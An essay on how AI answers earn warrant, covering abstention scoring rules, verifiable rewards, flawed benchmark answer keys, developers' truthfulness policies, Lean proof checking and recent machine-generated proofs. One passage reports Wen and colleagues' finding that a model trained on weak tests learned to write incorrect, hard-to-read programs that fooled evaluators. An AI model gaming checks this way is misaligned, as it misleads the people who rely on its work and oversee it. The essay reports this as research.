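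Other researchers write the rule differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses smaller rewards and penalties, while *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing mistakes. The table shows each rule with a threshold of 0.75.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
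| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.15 |
| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The model should abstain under all three rules. The rules differ only in scale and starting point, so the best choice is always the same under all of them.

All of these rules concern warrant more than truth, since they specify how sure a model should be before it makes a claim. They resemble the philosophers' rule that a speaker needs good grounds, but replace "good" with a number that somebody has to choose. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds if the instructions state them. People therefore define how much confidence is enough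 for a model to answer, but their choice doesn't determine whether the answer is right.

A stated threshold also works only if the model knows how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident of a set of answers but gets only 60 per cent of them right. It will follow the rule and answer every question, losing an average of 0.6 points on each. Models may also give too little weight to their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B abstained more when it was less confident. But a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold, when it should have offset a full point.

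Deciding what to do is harder when nobody has told the model the threshold. Kalai and colleagues compare a hidden penalty to an exam with unannounced rules, which students would call unfair. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deliberately hides the penalty from the products it tests, which search documents before answering. A mistake loses 4 points, so answering is worthwhile only at 80 per cent confidence or more. Few customers will mention a threshold, so the test is a good measure of what they will get, though a poor measure of whether a product can follow instructions.

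Developers can use these penalties in training as well as in tests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty teaches a model one threshold, so a developer who wants a model to be more cautious about medicine than about trivia generally has to retrain the model or choose another.

### What an automatic check decides

A program can apply any of these scoring rules if it can check whether an answer is right, as the automatic checks behind verifiable rewards do in subjects such as programming. A rater's preference for confident prose doesn't affect whether a sorting program returns the expected list, but people still choose which lists to test it on.

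Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how much this choice matters. They rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. Evaluators accepted 47.9 per cent of incorrect programs, up from 29.6 per cent before training. Some of these programs were hard to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed many of the benchmark's tests.

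When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing all of the benchmark's tests, the programs became more accurate and misled people much less often. So using an automatic check doesn't ensure that training favours correct programs, but making the check more thorough can help.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish verifiable rewards from preference training. They call it a *specification failure* when a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, because the check was supposed to track correctness. But a reward model that favours falsehoods raters like may be working as designed, since it was built to predict preferences. A faulty test fails by a standard its designers already accepted, so they have a reason to correct it even if everybody is happy with the programs it passes.

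In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for extending learning from results well beyond programming. They think AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions rather than from human data and human judgements made before the results are known. For example, an agent could learn from people's reports of how a cake tasted instead of a rater's prediction from the recipe. Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent asked to improve a user's fitness could take its reward from measurements such as her heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

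The agent can't persuade a heart-rate monitor that its advice was good, which removes the problem Wen and colleagues found with evaluators. But the reward now depends on what the monitor measures, and a beta-blocker would lower a user's resting heart rate without making her fitter. Silver and Sutton envisage users' feedback correcting the choice of measurements, so people would still help decide what counts as success. Neither her heart rate nor the effect of the agent's advice on it depends on that decision, so an agent could discover an effective training method that every coach had rejected.

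### Faulty tests and answer keys

Experts make mistakes even when they have time to check their work. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, and a program grades a model's answers by comparing them with the mathematicians' answers. In June 2026 its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, published a version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If the error was in the mathematician's answer, the program would have marked a correct answer wrong and accepted one that repeated the mistake.

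SWE-bench Verified had a similar flaw. It measures how well models repair faults in real software by running tests on their repairs. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 and called it "Verified" because software developers had screened its 500 problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the problem's description never mentioned.

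The models' failures helped the auditors decide where to look. When capable models keep failing a problem, either the problem is hard or the test is faulty, and reviewers have to compare the test with what the description asks for to find out which. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembered the original repair might pass by using the unmentioned function name, while a model that worked out its own correct repair would fail.

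The audit examined only problems that models often fail, and flawed tests are probably more common among those, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems it found are about 16 per cent of all 500, so the overall share is at least that high. The audit also couldn't find many tests that were too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

FrontierMath is a real example like the imagined faulty answer key for drug interactions. Experts had written and reviewed its problems, and researchers relied on the scores, but this didn't make any wrong answer on the key correct, even while everyone accepted it.

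The software case is more complicated, because a program is correct only relative to what it is supposed to do. If the description asks for a repair but the test also requires a certain name, the conflict is between two things people wrote. Reviewers could have resolved it by adding the name to the description, which would have made some repairs incorrect. The standard depends constitutively on human decisions, but whether a given program meets it does not.

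People corrected both benchmarks by examining one another's work and giving reasons, which is another case of evidential dependence. The models also contributed, because their wrong or supposedly wrong answers gave the auditors something to investigate. The models didn't have to be participants in Brandom's sense to do this, much as an unexpected instrument reading can lead a scientist to reconsider a theory.

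### Written standards of truth

Most questions people ask models have no test or answer key, so developers also write policies on how a model should handle truth. These policies differ in how they weigh evidence, expert opinion and neutrality.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asks them to take an objective point of view by default. Where people disagree, a model should describe the significant views, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each one attention in proportion to its support and the evidence for it. But a view can have support that doesn't match the evidence. In 2006 the FDA supported the claim that combining triptans and SSRIs was dangerous, though the evidence consisted of 29 weak case reports. A model that gave more weight to support than to evidence would have stressed the danger rather than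 the doubt about it.

Anthropic deals with this conflict more directly in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The company asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is Price's norm of sincerity. The first requirement is closer to his norm of having adequate grounds.

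On the triptan question, Anthropic's approach would have allowed a model to doubt the alert before the FDA did. The risk is that a model will rely on its own reading of the evidence when officials know more. A regulator may have seen confidential trial data, for example, so its warning is itself evidence. A well-calibrated model would take this into account, but the instruction to be calibrated doesn't specify how much weight to give the warning.

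In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that limits US federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not build partisan judgements into a model's outputs. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put both principles into their contracts, ask vendors for documents about their models and give users a way to report problems.

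The two principles can conflict, because evidence sometimes supports one political party's claims. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and mentions "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to. But whether employers respond differently to identical applications under different names is an empirical question. A model that accurately reported a study of this would follow the first principle, and an official might still think it had broken the second and could end a contract over it.

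These documents say little about how a model should take account of who is speaking. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Loi (2026) proposes an explicit "epistemic constitution", a set of public norms for how AI systems form and express beliefs. In his experiments, models rated the strength of identical arguments attributed to different groups. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got almost the same rating whichever group it was attributed to, 0.74 and 0.72, so the model wasn't simply biased against CODEPINK. It may have marked the national security argument down because an anti-war group seemed unlikely to make it.

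Loi thinks models should sometimes take an argument's source into account. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against his interests. But Loi thinks a model should judge separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. Doubting that CODEPINK wrote an argument isn't a reason to think the argument is weak. In an earlier set of conversations, one model had endorsed both judging arguments regardless of who makes them and considering the source, but hadn't explained when to do each.

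He rejects what he calls a *Platonic* constitution, which would prescribe the correct way to reason and by default treat sources as irrelevant. His own *Liberal* constitution has eight principles, including making reasons and sources visible, expressing appropriate confidence, and changing a view in response to reasons but not to social pressure alone. Two models could follow all eight and still reach different conclusions. He tests each principle by asking whether people who want to sustain cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it.

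This test is close to a practice view of warrant because it makes proper belief depend on what participants in a shared practice could accept. But the participants need grounds for accepting or rejecting a principle. The tobacco executive deserves extra credit because people seldom make false admissions that damage themselves. If such admissions turned out to be false as often as other statements, participants could reasonably reject the principle, and they would be appealing to reliability. The word "self-correcting" raises a similar question, because a community that merely changed its mind often wouldn't be correcting anything.

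Loi limits the proposal to claims that people have to take at least partly on trust. He accepts that the source of a mathematical proof is irrelevant, because a reader can inspect the steps without knowing who wrote them.

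## Machine proofs and strategies that people cannot follow

A reader can ignore who wrote a proof only if she can follow its steps. Machines now produce proofs that nobody has followed from beginning to end, and they win games with strategies that experts struggle to explain. If people can't give or assess the reasons for a result, a defender of the practice view must say that either nobody has warrant for believing it or the warrant comes from something else. It helps to ask separately whether the result is true, whether anyone has warrant for believing it, and whether anyone understands why it is true.

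### Learning from the rules of a game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone, without seeing any human games. For each position, its network produced a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the result, and a search used these numbers to look ahead. AlphaZero played against itself millions of times, and an algorithm adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had selected and to bring its estimates closer to the actual results. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

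People wrote the rules of chess, so they decided what counts as winning, but this gives them little control over which positions are winning. For more than a century, chess players believed that a king and knight in a certain defensive position could hold out against a king and two bishops. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a program work backwards from every possible win, and it found that the bishops win, though sometimes only after more than 60 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the chess federation could decide whether such a position was a win in a tournament. It raised the limit for some endings and later lowered it again, but it couldn't change how many moves the bishops needed.

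Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people some of what AlphaZero had learned. They looked for concepts in its activations, in the form of directions that separated the line of play it chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if a second network got better at similar positions after training on examples of it. Four top grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four improved, although they had learned from examples rather than verbal explanations.

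Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The players might also have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues describe its knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but they had already discarded the concepts that the second network couldn't learn. So people can probably learn some of the concepts that AlphaZero found first, but we don't know how many they can't learn.

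The study counted an expert's move as right if AlphaZero preferred it. AlphaZero could be wrong about a position, but anyone who knows its record has good reason to trust its move over a grandmaster's, whether or not the grandmaster later understands it.

### A proof too long to survey

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could be turned into a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the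 first map was the smallest, so no map needs five. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". As Perera explains in a Substack essay, a proof had always been something a competent person could survey and hold in mind. Tymoczko thought belief in the theorem now rested partly on an experiment, which was running a machine. He imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, publishes many proofs that the others can check. Simon later announces results too hard for them and gives only "Simon says" as justification, which the Martians come to accept as a method of proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

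But people have also accepted flawed proofs that they could survey. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Perera also mentions the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages by many authors, so anyone who accepts it relies on other people's work. It is hard to see why relying on a well-tested program must be different in kind.

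Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can be entitled to rely on a computer's proof without following it. By **entitlement** he meant warrant that someone can have without being able to state or even understand what provides it. He thought we are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if we understand it and have no reason to doubt it, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Even if the computer has no mind, it has a rational source behind it, such as the people who designed the program. On Burge's view, seeing the printout gives us access to the result without being part of the evidence for it. Similarly, a mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of the third step, but "my memory is reliable" isn't one of the proof's premises.

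The comparison with memory is a good argument that warrant doesn't require holding every step in mind. Burge's default entitlement is more doubtful when a language model wrote the proof. Models write fluent mathematics whether or not the argument works, so a proof's intelligibility is poor evidence that it is correct. A reader who knows this has a reason for doubt, and by Burge's account she needs further grounds before she may believe the result.

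### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker can provide what she needs. Lean, the one that AI developers mostly use, works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or a model writes a derivation. It usually consists of short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean expands these into a complete record of small logical steps.
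3. A small program called the **kernel** goes through the record and tests whether each step follows by one of a few fixed rules.
4. If every step passes and the record ends in the theorem, Lean accepts the proof. Otherwise it rejects it.

It doesn't matter how anyone found the derivation. A model could have hit on it by luck after a thousand wrong attempts. The user has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not the model. Kernels of proof checkers have contained errors, but a kernel is small enough for experts to read, and independently written kernels can check the same record again. The user must also check that the file contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps. In 2005 the proof checker Coq verified Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, so people no longer have to rely on Appel and Haken's original programs.

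The kernel can't test whether the formal theorem is the one that the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants to prove that pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, never run out. She should write:

- for every number n, there is a larger number p such that p is prime *and* p + 2 is prime

By mistake she writes:

- for every number n, there is a larger number p such that *if* p is prime, *then* p + 2 is prime

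The second statement is trivial. Any even p larger than both n and 2 satisfies it, because p isn't prime, which makes the "if" part false and the conditional true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and the kernel would have made no error, but she would have learned nothing about pairs of primes. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the formal statement with what she meant. The truth of either statement doesn't depend on her or on how mathematicians use their words, although what she meant does.

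A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 and the original gives 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof was valid and the theorem was true, but the written argument was still wrong.

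### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same kind of gap has appeared in the most famous machine proof so far. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. According to the system's proof, it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and reached the proof in 88 hours. Producing and checking a version in Lean took another 17 hours.

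The same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* cautioned that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute hadn't accepted it. The proof is 166 pages long, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) said that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had read all of it.

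In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper limits how sharply a function and its first m derivatives can vary, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, which makes it weaker. For a later estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean's acceptance of the code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

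They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in general. This argument concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often models mistranslate ordinary papers. The same limit would apply to people who followed any fixed procedure.

The mismatch probably does not undermine the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, published after mathematicians met at the Royal Society on 29 October, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem currently has better support than the paper about it. Someone who has compared the formal statement with the Clay Institute's wording, and who trusts Lean's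 kernel, has strong warrant for believing that such flows can break down, but much less for believing a particular lemma on page 95. The comparison takes expertise but far less work than reading 166 pages.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

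A day after OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, it withdrew three and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI said that its own audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the total, but this counts only the faults found within a day.

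Mathematicians have been slow to confirm the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in computer science. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings by the time of publication. At the end of November, Infobae still described the advances on open problems as "possible".

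A reader who wants to judge an unformalised manuscript by its source needs to know how often the model's finished proofs are wrong. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish the ones the model failed to solve. If the model produced no finished proofs for those problems, the failures are little evidence against the proofs it completed. If it presented thousands of faulty proofs as correct and somebody screened them out, the reliability of the published manuscripts depends on how thorough that screening was.

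Someone can take responsibility for a proof without following it. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, although a model had generated the arguments. But it called the October manuscripts "raw research data". If asserting is a way of taking responsibility, OpenAI asserted the ten results more fully than the 722 from October.

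Outsiders have even less to go on with a proof that OpenAI announced on 26 October. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee members themselves say they would like to be convinced that it is correct. The proof may be right, but for now most mathematicians could only take it on trust, as Tymoczko's Martians do with proofs they can't check.

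### Proofs as messages

Some mathematicians think correctness is the wrong thing to argue about. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) describes a proof as "neither correct nor incorrect, but an invitation to a conversation". It takes up the 1979 argument by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis that a proof is a message. Colleagues read it, explain it to one another and simplify it, and so come to trust the theorem. On this view, a proof that a machine has verified but nobody can read would transmit only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

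Taken literally, this is a strong practice view of proof, and the sign error counts against it. The three withdrawn manuscripts were also invitations to a conversation, and OpenAI withdrew them because an argument didn't work. Collas (2026), a mathematician worried about what automation will do to his profession, still writes that "a proof answers to no one's permission". One bit can also be useful, since an engineer who learns that a program can never read past the end of a list may not need to know anything else about the proof.

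A more careful version of the view concerns what makes proofs valuable. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) grants that machines could generate correct proofs, but denies that correctness is enough to make a proof valuable. On its account, the questions must come from mathematicians who want to extend what they already know, and mathematicians must be able to read and understand the answers. This is plausible if the value is understanding, which a correct proof may not provide.

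Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that if somebody says 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. He said that to understand a result is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could work it out again from the idea. Someone who uses a calculator has excellent warrant for believing that the answer is 17,947, but may not know why it had to be odd.

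Being able to check every step of a proof isn't enough for understanding either. In July 2026 mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which somebody had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a map moves points according to polynomial formulas and stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Anyone with the right training could verify the counterexample by a short calculation, but the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle". He then wrote an explanation that built it up from the multiplication of simpler polynomials. The calculation had already given readers about as much warrant as mathematics can offer, and Tao's explanation added a reason to expect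 that a counterexample like this one would work.

Tao has also noticed that AI solutions often lead to less further work than solutions used to. The person who prompted the model may be unable to answer questions or give a talk, so there are fewer seminars and fewer newcomers to the field. The practice view explains well why this is a loss to mathematicians, but the counterexample would refute the conjecture even if nobody gave a talk about it.

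### Knowledge without knowers

Machines might keep accumulating theorems that no person understands. Suppose one model proves a theorem, Lean accepts the proof, a second model uses the theorem to prove another, and nobody reads either proof. Chuma and colleagues ask whether this would be knowledge. Two of the four work for a company that sells the memory hardware they recommend for recording how machines reach their results, but their answers to this question don't depend on the hardware.

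Karl Popper argued in the 1960s that a book of logarithms printed by a computer contains "objective knowledge" even if nobody ever opens it. This may be a reasonable use of the word "knowledge", but it applies to the book's contents and leaves open whether anybody has warrant for a belief.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as true belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, and she holds that a virtue includes a motive, the desire to be in contact with reality. Chuma and colleagues think that nothing in the exchange between a model and a proof checker has this desire. If they are right, a theorem proved this way probably isn't knowledge on her account, however reliable the process is. But under this requirement, a plover that finds its way back to its nest also seems to lack knowledge. The requirement also makes knowledge depend on a motive even where the motive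 has no effect on whether the belief is true.

Reliabilists would say that the second model, if it has beliefs, has warrant for believing the theorem, because the process almost never yields falsehoods. A person who read the formal statement and believed it could also have warrant without following the proof.

In his later work, Sosa describes a grade of knowledge above animal knowledge, in which the believer also competently assesses the risk of going wrong. Chuma and colleagues argue that current machines don't reach this grade. A model searching for a proof drops most approaches based on a learned estimate of which are promising, and neither the model nor the checker assesses how reliable that estimate is.

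An approach that the model dropped can't make an accepted proof invalid. If someone had found the same derivation by rolling dice, the proof checker's kernel would still accept it, and the theorem would be just as well supported. Poor judgment about which approaches are promising slows the search or makes it miss a more illuminating proof. The risks to the truth of the result are that the kernel is faulty or that the formal statement isn't the intended one. A machine could assess the first risk by checking the proof with another kernel. Assessing the second is harder, but a model that had read the mathematician's paper might notice that she had written "if" where she meant "and". Chuma and colleagues don't deny that some future machine could assess its own risks.

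A defender of the practice view would ask who is entitled to assert the theorem, and who must recognize that entitlement. Chuma and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that adherence to the truth implies adherence to a society that respects it, and they think machines have no such society. But the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to IBTimes Australia. If they challenged one another's arguments and dropped those they couldn't defend, they outwardly did what Brandom's speakers do. The defender could count this as a justificatory practice, but she would then have to accept that such a practice need not be human. She could instead exclude it because people haven't given the agents the status of participants. In that case she may be right to withhold the word "knowledge", but the derivation would still be valid,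 and any engineer who relied on the theorem would get the same results whether or not it counted as knowledge.

Chuma and colleagues also consider where the tests come from. They conjecture that machines left to themselves would keep solving problems but would run out of new ones. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go much as AlphaZero learned chess. It won 100 games to none against an earlier program that had learned partly from human games, but it never changed the rules of Go or replaced it with a more interesting game.

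There is some evidence against this. Infobae reports that some of the questions behind the October manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed, and that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI could have thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* calls a similar possibility "troubling", because machines that stated the definitions, posed the conjectures and proved the theorems would leave mathematicians nothing to do. But choosing problems worth solving is a separate skill, and a reward for passing the checker wouldn't teach it directly, since Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it proves a trivial statement or settles an old conjecture.
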